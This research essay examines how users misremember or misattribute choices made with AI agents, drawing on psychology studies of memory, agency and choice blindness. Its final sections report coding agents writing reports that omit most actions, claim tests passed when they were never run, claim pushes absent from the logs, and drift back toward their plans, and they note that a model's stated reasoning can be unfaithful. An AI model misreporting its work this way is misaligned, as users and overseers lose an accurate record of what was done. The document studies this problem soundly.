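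In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka argues that it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose their use of AI from memory alone. The experiment supports this for mixed work after a week. The researchers tested only that delay, so the experiment doesn't show how soon the problem begins. Participants also did all the original work in one long session. People might remember real work better if they care more about it, or worse if they spread it over months.

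### From sentences to an agent's actions

Nobody appears to have replicated *The AI Memory Gap* yet, or to have run a similar experiment with an agent, in which users return after a week and say which choices were their own. Zindulka and colleagues note that the person always made the final decision in their experiment, and they expect memory to be worse when the AI decides on its own. This is plausible, but the errors probably depend on how the user was involved.

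Giving an instruction should leave the user with fairly good cues that the idea was their own. To ask for a hotel near the venue for under $200, they have to think about where they need to be and what they can afford, then put it into words. They may later remember those reasons as well as the request, or they may remember only the general aim. If they remember only that they wanted something cheap, they may think the non-refundable rate was part of the request, even though they never mentioned refunds.

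An approval gives the user much less to remember. Clicking a button takes little thought, and one click looks much like the next, so a user who approves fifty requests has few details to tell them apart. Lange and colleagues' participants remembered their own poses well, but they had invented each one. A user may still conclude that they must have approved the room, because they know the product normally asks, but they would conclude the same even if the confirmation screen had failed to appear.

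Revising an agent's proposal is closer to the situation in which people did worst. Suppose the agent picks a hotel, and the user changes the room type, adds a late checkout and writes to a colleague about how convenient the location is. Later, the user will remember thinking about the hotel and may take that memory as evidence that they found it. If the results for ideas also apply here, users who carefully improve an agent's work could be especially likely to remember its choices as their own. They would also remember what they approved better, so this is no reason to revise less.

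The opposite mistake is likely when the user has the idea and the agent does everything else. A user may suggest staying within walking distance to avoid taxis, and the agent may then find the hotel and write an itinerary that lists "walking distance" among the reasons for choosing that hotel. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, participants credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had supplied the wording. A user who reads only the itinerary could likewise credit the agent with the idea of staying within walking distance.

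If the agent never mentioned a choice, the user may still say who made it when shown the receipt, but only by guessing from what seems plausible. Suppose the receipt shows the cheapest rate, without free cancellation. A user who normally buys the cheapest rate might assume they asked for it, while one who always pays for free cancellation might blame the agent. Either could be right, but a correct answer would show only that the user knows their own habits.

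Some evidence, including Lange and colleagues' experiment, suggests that people confuse the sources of actions as well as ideas. In *Effects of Age and Self-Performance on Memory*, Kersten, Earles and Brymer (2021) showed younger and older adults videos of people performing actions and had them perform some of the actions themselves. A week later, both age groups were equally likely to remember doing something they had only watched. Researchers have suggested that watching a movement activates the same parts of the brain as making it, which would limit the effect to visible human actions. Lange and colleagues found no support for that explanation, so users could make the same mistake about actions they watch an agent perform on a screen.

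Users may also forget where the information behind a choice came from. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test soon afterwards, participants recognised the statements well but had almost no memory of whether they came from an AI site or a human one. They hardly remembered which website each statement came from either, so they may have paid no attention to sources. Similarly, a user choosing between hotels might remember that one was "quiet" but not whether a guest review, the hotel or the agent described it that way.

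### Remembering what one chose

People's beliefs about a choice also affect how they remember the options. They tend to remember the option they chose as having more good features, and the one they rejected as having more bad ones. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports no such bias when somebody else assigned the option. This might seem to help tell the user's choices from the agent's, since users would remember their own more favourably.

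Benney and Henkel (2006) found an exception that resembles how agents choose for users. They gave people a series of choices between two options. Some participants chose freely, while the researchers told others that they had assigned an option either at random or in the participant's best interest, based on a personality profile. Those who believed an option was in their best interest remembered it with the same kind of favourable bias as those who had chosen. Similarly, a user whose agent picks a hotel to suit their preferences may remember its advantages much as if they had compared the options themselves, so a favourable memory is poor evidence of who chose.

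Researchers can also change what people believe they chose. In one experiment in *Memory attributions for choices*, they "reminded" some participants that they had picked an option they had rejected. Those participants' memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* describes a less direct method. Participants chose between two faces on each trial, and on some trials the researchers presented the rejected face as the chosen one. People who missed the swap later recognised faces as accurately as before, but misremembered some of the rejected ones as their choices.

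An agent's report could have a similar effect if it describes the booking as "the non-refundable rate you chose". A user who doesn't clearly remember choosing the rate might accept this description. A month later, they could remember the rate as their own choice, and if asked again, they would only repeat what the agent had told them.

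## Feeling and judging that one caused the outcome

A user who can't remember where a choice came from may still have a sense of having caused the result. Psychologists call this the sense of agency and distinguish two forms. The *feeling of agency* is the immediate, unreflective sense of having caused something, as when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. The *judgement of agency* is the considered answer a person gives afterwards when asked whether they caused it.

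In the hotel example, the user may feel a sense of agency when they click "approve" and the confirmation appears. If a colleague asks a month later whether they booked the hotel themselves, their answer is a judgement, which can draw on later events such as how the trip went. Both differ from source memory, because a person can remember that somebody else proposed a plan and still feel that they made it happen.

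### Measuring a feeling through time

Researchers usually measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much they caused an event. The feeling is harder to measure because people barely notice it until something goes wrong, and asking them about it would produce a judgement. Researchers therefore rely on a distortion in how people perceive time. When a voluntary action has a clear effect, the two seem closer together than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported this in 2002 and named it *intentional binding*. In *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency*, for example, 64 participants perceived an action 66 milliseconds later and the tone that followed it 105 milliseconds earlier than in comparison conditions.

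Researchers commonly measure binding in two ways. In one, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted and when the effect occurred. In the other, interval estimation, they estimate the time between the two in milliseconds. Interval estimation is quicker and leaves their eyes free for another task, but it can't show whether the action or the effect seemed to shift. People are also bad at judging milliseconds, so researchers average many estimates and can't use binding to tell how someone felt about one particular booking.

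Psychologists disagree about what binding reflects. Haggard and colleagues found that the effect reversed when a movement was involuntary, which suggests that intention matters. Buehner argued in 2012 that binding comes from causation instead, with two events seeming closer together in time when a person believes one caused the other. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding did not depend on the brain predicting which effect a movement would have, which calls another part of the original explanation into question.

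The best reply to the causal account is that binding can differ between two situations in which the person's action has an effect. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents showed less binding when the commander ordered them to give the victim painful shocks than when they chose freely. This doesn't settle the dispute, because people under orders may also see the commander as the real cause.

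Binding would not be a good guide to who chose the hotel on either account, because a user who clicks "approve" intends the click and causes the booking to go ahead, no matter who picked the hotel.

### Giving a command to a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) measured both the feeling and the judgement of having caused the outcome in people who gave simple commands to a computer program with a synthetic voice. The program was far simpler than an AI agent.

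In the first online experiment, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. The voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the 120 rounds, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated the direction they had chosen. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The delays between events were all under three-quarters of a second, and participants estimated one of them after each round.

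The 35 people analyzed, out of 36 recruited, underestimated the delay between their key press and the beep, which indicates binding. Their estimates of the next delay, between the beep and the voice, showed no clear error either way. They overestimated the last delay, between the voice and the movement, by about half a standard deviation. Choosing the direction made no detectable difference.

The second experiment removed the beep and gave people a reason to care about the result. Participants directed a ghost-shaped character left or right to win or lose ten points. When they could choose the direction, they chose to win points 99% of the time. They estimated delays and also rated the extent to which they had caused the character's movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

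The analysis included 47 of the 50 people recruited. Relative to the error expected for a delay of that length, they underestimated the time from key press to voice by an average of 42 milliseconds and overestimated the time from voice to movement by an average of 31 milliseconds. These averages imply effects of about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. The second effect could be due to chance, but the difference between the two almost certainly wasn't. Binding was again about the same whether the participant or the computer had chosen the direction.

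In their ratings, though, participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had chosen it, even if they won points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over a computer's first response to a command but not over the final outcome. They conclude that people still judge that they caused the outcome if it is meaningful and their command was specific.

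The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Only the second experiment asked for judgements, so the study did not compare judgements of meaningful and meaningless outcomes. That experiment did show that a specific command made a difference. Participants also never estimated the whole time from their key press to the final movement. The last delay began with the computer's voice, so binding there may have been weak partly because the participant wasn't the one acting.

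The experiments also show that binding was weaker for the final movement, but not necessarily that it was absent. Didion and colleagues calculated how much error the length of each delay would predict, then analysed the remaining error. This remainder averages about zero across all the rounds, so if it is below zero for one delay, it must be above zero for another.

The ratings are encouraging for attribution because they changed with the decision source, whereas the measure of feeling did not detectably change with it. But participants knew which key they had just pressed and had only one choice to keep track of. When a user asks for a hotel under $200 and the agent picks the rate, the request specifies a price limit but not the refund terms. A user who remembers giving precise instructions might then judge that they caused the whole booking.

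Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility. That may help people take responsibility, but a user who never learned there was a refundable rate could reflect at length without working out who passed it over.

### Commands between people

Didion and colleagues modelled their first experiment on one with human pairs, reported in *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014). A "leader" pressed a key, which produced a tone, and a "follower" responded to the tone by pressing another key as quickly as possible. In a second experiment, the follower's key press also produced a tone. Both people estimated the delays and swapped roles halfway through.

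Leaders perceived the time between the first tone and the follower's key press as shorter than followers did, by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment (28 people) and 0.55 in the second (23 people). The two groups showed no clear difference for the follower's tone (0.10). As with the computer, people seemed to feel some agency over another party's response but not over what that response produced.

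Pfister and colleagues compared leaders with followers, but Didion and colleagues had no human follower to compare with. The comparison matters because participants in Pfister and colleagues' first experiment underestimated almost every delay, whichever role they were in, so underestimating a delay isn't enough to show agency. Unlike followers, leaders could also choose when to begin, which may have strengthened their binding.

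Pfister and colleagues suggest that the final tone may have come too long after the leader's action, or after too many other events. Either would be a much bigger obstacle with an agent that works for an hour and takes hundreds of steps, so experiments on delays of under a second can't show what the agent's user feels about the result.

Giving an order may reduce the sense of agency of both the person who gives it and the person who carries it out, as it did in Caspar and colleagues' experiment. A weaker feeling in one person therefore doesn't imply a stronger feeling in the other, and a user who feels little agency may still have made the choice.

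*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on. Only the commanders decided what the order would be, which is the difference that matters for attribution. The two groups' interval estimates did not differ detectably, but their feelings of responsibility did. Because nobody in the experiment acted directly, the result can't show whether both groups felt a lot of agency or very little.

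### When the AI adds something

Agents often do more than the user asked, and an earlier experiment tested how this affects both forms of agency. In *Who did it?*, Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024) showed 28 people AI-generated pictures of lions and human faces. Participants clicked where they wanted a feature such as the nose to move. Sometimes the head turned realistically. Sometimes it turned but the lion also became a fox, or an adult became a child. The other pictures became distorted or dissolved into abstract shapes. Participants estimated the delay after their click and rated how strongly they felt they had created the image.

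Their ratings were highest for the realistic pictures, lower for the changed and distorted ones, and lowest for the abstract ones. Binding, however, was strongest for the abstract pictures. It was clearly stronger than for the changed or distorted ones, but the difference from the realistic ones could be chance. Yet each time, participants had contributed only a single click in an area the researchers had marked. The researchers suggest that the abstract pictures may have affected attention or arousal, both of which can alter how people perceive time.

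They found no difference in binding between the realistic pictures and those in which the AI had changed the animal or person. They see this as an opportunity for designers, since an AI might add unrequested elements without reducing the user's sense of agency. But it is a problem for attribution, because users couldn't rely on that sense to notice that the AI had made a choice of its own. Participants could at least see that the lion had become a fox, and they rated their agency lower, but refund terms in small type are much easier to miss. The experiment was small, though, and the researchers consider interval estimation "not ideal" for establishing whether binding occurred at all.

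People can also feel less agency when the aim of the task hasn't changed. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The software combined the user's command with its own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steered alone, and at α = 1 the software chose the direction. As α rose, people performed better but reported less agency, even though they were still trying to reach an object. A user who picks a hotel and lets an agent fill in the forms might feel less agency for a similar reason, although the choice of hotel was theirs. Automation doesn't always have this effect, and Collier and colleagues cite studies in which it increased the sense of agency.

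### Saying "I" and crediting the AI

In more realistic work, the answer can depend on the research method. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied graduate students who built websites for real businesses by vibe coding (describing what they wanted in ordinary language and letting an AI build it). Nine students recorded a session while thinking aloud.

These builders used verbs of making in the first person 131 times and with the AI as the subject 69 times. But the researchers judged that the builders credited the AI with making something 130 times and themselves 66 times. A builder might say "I'm changing the menu" while typing a request, then "it made that look good" when the result appeared. The builders' share of the credit fell from 38% to 28% during the sessions.

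Boussioux and colleagues take this to mean that people experienced the session as their own activity but correctly sensed that the AI made the design decisions. That is plausible, but they had no independent record of who made each decision, so the counts can't show whether the credit was accurate. An AI model did the initial coding, and the researchers hadn't finished checking it. Thinking aloud also encourages people to say "I". One of the nine built the site by hand, so some first-person phrases may have been literally true.

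In a separate survey, 57 builders rated whether they or the AI had led the work, averaging 67 out of 100 in their own favour. A researcher with only this survey would conclude that builders mostly saw the work as theirs, the opposite of what the counts of credit alone would suggest. Both conclusions could be right, since a person can lead a project without making most of its design choices.

The recordings also suggest how someone might wrongly conclude that they asked for something. In the eight exchanges where Boussioux and colleagues could compare speech with prompts, builders voiced 38 intentions but typed only 27 of them. One builder said they didn't want AI-generated images but left this out of the prompt. If the AI had happened to use photographs, the builder could have remembered wanting them and concluded that they had caused the choice. The sample is far too small to estimate how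 often people make this mistake.

### How observers assign cause and blame

A user's judgement may be biased because their own work is involved, so it helps to know how outsiders judge similar cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and the US short stories in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. The stories stated who had done what, so the experiments tested only how participants judged the decision source, not whether they could remember it or work it out.

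One party gave an instruction and the other did the hacking. The instruction either specified both the goal and the method ("make money by hacking bank accounts", in effect) or only the harmless goal of making money. In the original stories a human instructed an AI. Carro and Lagnado then recruited 160 more people for a version in which an AI instructed a human. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100:

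| Instruction | Party rated | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and method | Instructor | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Goal and method | Hacker | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Goal only | Instructor | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Goal only | Hacker | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

In every row, participants rated a human as more causal and more blameworthy than an AI that made the same contribution. The gap was largest for a hacker following full instructions, who got a blame rating of 87 if human and 47 if AI. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse.

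Participants did not always rate the human as more causal. When the instruction gave only a goal, they rated whoever chose to hack, human or AI, as the main cause, which matches the source of the decision. But when an AI specified both the goal and the method, they rated the human who followed its instructions as more causal, 84 to 56, even though they knew the plan had come from the AI. The one they rated as more causal was therefore not the one that chose the plan, and a low causal rating for the AI would not be evidence that they had mistaken the plan's source.

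The way a story describes an AI can also change how people rate its user. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Although the user still asked only for money, the user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants also rated the user lower than in the original story, but their ratings of the AI barely changed.

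These were fictional crimes, and people may judge a disappointing hotel booking differently, since blame probably matters more in a bank robbery. Still, two users could agree about who chose the room but rate their own part differently because one thinks of "the agent" as one thing and the other knows it contains a model, a browser and a booking service.

### Agency with and without a choice

People can also claim agency over things that somebody else did. Pfister and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which two people moved a computer mouse together and then rated how much they had caused it to stop. Participants claimed a good deal of agency over stops the other person had made, if they had first heard the name of the object the cursor stopped on. An agent that announces "I'll look for somewhere near the venue" and then books a hotel nearby creates a similar sequence,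 because the user has the idea in mind before the result appears and may feel that it came from them.

Outcomes can affect these claims too. According to *Who did it?*, Tajima and colleagues found that people tended to credit themselves with correct actions and attribute incorrect ones to the system. If this carries over to agents, two users with the same booking history may disagree about who made the choice. One who enjoys the hotel may feel that they found it, while one who loses $168 by cancelling may feel that the agent chose the non-refundable rate.

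Telling people that they caused an outcome may be enough to make them judge that they did. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people worked alongside a computer. Participants showed no sign of the binding found between human partners, but they judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them so. An agent's report that credits the user with a choice could therefore affect this judgement as well as the user's memory.

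A user can therefore feel a strong sense of agency over a choice the agent made and a weak one over a choice they made themselves. When the judgement is correct, as it mostly was in Didion and colleagues' game, it is because the person knew who had chosen. A user who says they felt in control of the booking may be describing the experience accurately, but they could say the same whether they chose the non-refundable rate, approved it without reading it, or never knew there was another rate.

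## Explanations given afterwards by users and by agents

A colleague who sees the hotel receipt may ask why anyone would book a non-refundable room for a trip that might not happen. The user can answer from memory, ask the agent, or check the agent's report, the message it wrote on finishing to describe its work. Either way, the colleague will probably get a sensible reason, such as "It was cheaper".

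A user or an agent may later give a sensible reason for a choice even though that reason played no part in it. Psychologists were studying this problem in people long before AI agents existed, and researchers have begun to find versions of it in AI models.

### Reasons people can't observe in themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

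In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

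People also credit things that made no difference. In an experiment by Maier that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to join two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of this group said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

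Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, usually without realising it, instead of looking back at what happened in their minds. If so, an outsider who knows only the circumstances should give much the same answer.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people know what influenced their judgments by having women read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who hadn't read the application estimated the same effects from a brief description. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' estimates 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts correlated between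 −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation covers only five details, so the low figures are imprecise, but the readers showed no sign of knowing more than the outsiders.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a strict test, under which a correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. A user who correctly says they booked the cheap room to save money does not show self-knowledge by this test, because an observer could have guessed that reason from the receipt.

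### When people do know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The details the researchers varied may also have been only part of the cause, so people who named something else could have been right about what mattered most.

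The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses a decision with its causes. A shopper may know that they compared the fabrics and chose one pair without knowing what made that pair look better. This seems a fair reply to the claim that people know nothing about how they decide. But someone reconstructing a booking also needs the causes, because a hotel's place at the top of the page may explain why the agent or the user looked at it.

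The best recent evidence that people know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies involved 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers separately worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices. In the simplest model, an option's value is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights:

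value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is an option's score on an attribute and w is how much the person cares about that attribute. Someone with a large weight on size and almost none on traffic will usually take the bigger home, even on a busy road. Only about 40% of participants matched this model, so the researchers also fitted simpler rules, such as considering only one attribute.

The reported and fitted weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about which rule they had used. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to observers and paid them for accuracy, but the observers did worse than the people who had made the choices.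 This is a harder test than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers saw no choices, and the result suggests that people have some knowledge of their reasons that others lack.

These findings can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants could see and had good reason to weigh, whereas shoppers had no reason to think position mattered. A user who compared hotels by price and distance can probably say which counted for more, at least soon afterwards, but is much less likely to know that they favoured a hotel because the agent listed it last. If the agent did the comparing, the user has no weights of their own to report and can only guess at the agent's.

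### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also give reasons for a choice they never made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

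Participants detected only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who mentioned a swap in a later interview, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants were no more likely to detect a swap when the two faces looked quite different. Those given unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but still only a minority.

Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as the ones given without a swap. Some participants praised features that only the face they had been handed had, so they can't have been describing their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as liking her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

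Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two products and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents and asked people to sample their choice again while explaining it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

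A confident and specific reason is poor evidence that the person giving it made the choice. If an agent booked a non-refundable rate and the user later saw it on the receipt, the user might explain that their plans were firm and the discount was worth having. Their plans could well have been firm, but that may have played no part in the booking.

### Whether people really fail to notice

Some people in these experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 trials, the software swapped in the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants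 identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass.

Ten participants never objected to the swaps, and nine of those said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. They had defended a choice they knew wasn't theirs, which is a different problem from failing to notice the swap.

The evidence was weaker when Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29% of the rest. Their pupils widened after both reported and unreported swaps, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of surprise. But for faces this happened even with swaps that participants neither reported nor later identified, so a wider pupil may not mean the person knew what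 had happened.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were merely afraid to speak up. McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* likewise cites work in which many people missed swaps even after researchers had accounted for attention, engagement and social effects. Grassi and colleagues reply that such evidence is indirect and that people may be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of trickery. They accept that their results from a computer task may not fully apply to card tricks. It seems likely that some people miss the swap while others notice it and say nothing, and that people miss it more often when the options are hard to remember.

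Participants in these experiments had to explain a choice, and nobody encouraged them to say whether they had made it. A user who gives reasons for the non-refundable rate might still answer correctly if asked, "Did you pick that rate yourself?" Someone who wants to know who made a choice should therefore ask that question before asking for reasons.

### Swapping answers written by an AI

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to text written by AI. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Participants explicitly objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

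One participant chose an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information", although the answer was wrong.

The other 91% of cases include people who noticed and said nothing. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in the questionnaire afterwards. Many may also have had little preference to begin with. Participants' choices agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People are presumably better at remembering choices they care about, such as which hotel they want.

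The heading resembles an agent's report that wrongly credits the user with a choice. Wu's participants had chosen only moments earlier and could no longer see both answers. A user reading a report may have even less information to check it against, since they may never have seen the other rate.

### How much an agent's report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' reports with records of what the agents did. The study covers 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions.

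These sessions can leave a stated plan and a final report, both written by the agent, and an action log recorded by the surrounding software. To compare them, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of actions of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing task lists or other agents, and everything else.

*Divergence* is how far the agent departed from its plan. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed:

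divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of steps in the plan

*Omission* is the share of actions in the log that the report doesn't mention:

omission = 1 − number of log entries matched by a claim / number of log entries

*Repair* is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one, looks something up online, makes another edit and reads the result. It never runs the tests, but its report says it read the file, edited it and ran them. The sequences are:

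- Plan: read, write, execute
- Log: read, read, write, network, write, read
- Report: read, write, execute

Two of the three planned steps, "read, write", appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Two claims in the report match one log entry each, leaving four of the six entries unmentioned, so omission is 4/6. The report contains all three planned steps but shares only two of them with the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

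Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured *recoverability*. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the agent had taken. They scored the list with F1, which here is twice the number of correctly recovered actions divided by the combined length of the list and the log. If the model listed "read, write, execute" in the example, two of its actions would be correct and the score would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 6), or about 0.44.

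In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.202, or about a fifth of the log. The model had instructions not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer would assume some of those steps, such as opening a file before editing it, so a human reader might recover more.

### What the omission figure can't show

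A report has to leave out most of the work. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" counted as one action even if it covered twenty. A report with four claims about 59 actions would therefore have an omission rate of at least 93% (1 − 4/59), however well the agent wrote it. The observed median was 95%, which mostly reflects how short reports are.

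It also treats every action as equally important. Suppose the hotel agent takes 40 actions and writes one of these reports:

- "I searched the site, opened the listing nearest the venue, selected a room and paid for it."
- "I searched the site, opened the listing nearest the venue, selected the non-refundable rate to save $21 and paid for it."

Each report makes four claims that match four actions, so both omit 90% of the actions. Only the second includes the choice the user would want to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't measure how often reports leave out such choices, so their results can't show whether the missing 90% matters.

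Their other findings don't settle this either. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and developers may never have noticed some choices they would have wanted to change.

### Claims without evidence

The researchers also tried to check whether the claims in these short reports were accurate. They used a language model to compare claims with the log and label whether any action supported them. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the model on only 56% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.185 (1 is perfect agreement). The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% for the researchers.

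The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The hand-checked sample can't provide a better estimate, because they selected it to cover the model's different verdicts and included only claims that simpler matching rules couldn't settle. The failure is a concern for anyone who plans to have one model check another's report, since this model erred mostly in the agent's favour.

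The same model helped match claims with actions when the researchers calculated how much the reports omitted. They argue that its leniency could only have made the reports look more complete than they were. This is reasonable for false matches, but the model also rejected seven claims that the researchers accepted.

One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to a remote copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. About a third of all the claims described outcomes, such as whether tests passed or changes were pushed. Outcomes are what a user most wants to know, and they are often the hardest to check against a list of actions.

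Only 5% of claims described something the agent had not done. But a user who asks why the agent booked one rate needs to know that it passed over another. The log may not show this either, because an agent can pass over an option without making a tool call.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

Reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, log and report, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 39% of scores were positive. But repair rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55, so reports looked more like the plans when agents had departed further from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found much the same relationship after accounting for the lengths of the three records.

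Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every sequence of steps in the plan is also in the log. The report then can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so repair can't be positive. The highest possible repair score is divergence multiplied by the length of the plan and divided by the length of the report, so it rises with divergence. In the example, this limit is 1/3 × 3/3 = 1/3, which is the score the report received.

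In the sessions with the highest divergence, the reports tended to resemble the plan more, and the limit doesn't force scores to be positive when divergence is high. That makes the drift plausible, but the correlation of 0.55 probably overstates it. Comparing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation arises without drift.

The plan measures also rely on a language model to find plans in the agents' text. This model did better in the researchers' manual check. Of the steps it listed, 81% were in the text, and it missed no clear intention in 41 of 50 passages. But the results come only from coding sessions in which the agent stated a plan, and they don't show why reports drift. An agent might use its plan as an outline for the report, or its training might have led it to write tidy accounts.

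A report that describes the plan more closely than what the agent did would especially mislead someone who had approved that plan. If the user approved "find a hotel, compare refund terms, book", and the agent skipped the comparison but still reported doing it, the false report would be more convincing because it matched what the user remembered.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

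A user can also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or ask the agent afterwards why it did something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research, including Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. The reasoning may also be unavailable, since only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained separately recorded thinking. That thinking was typically about 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary.

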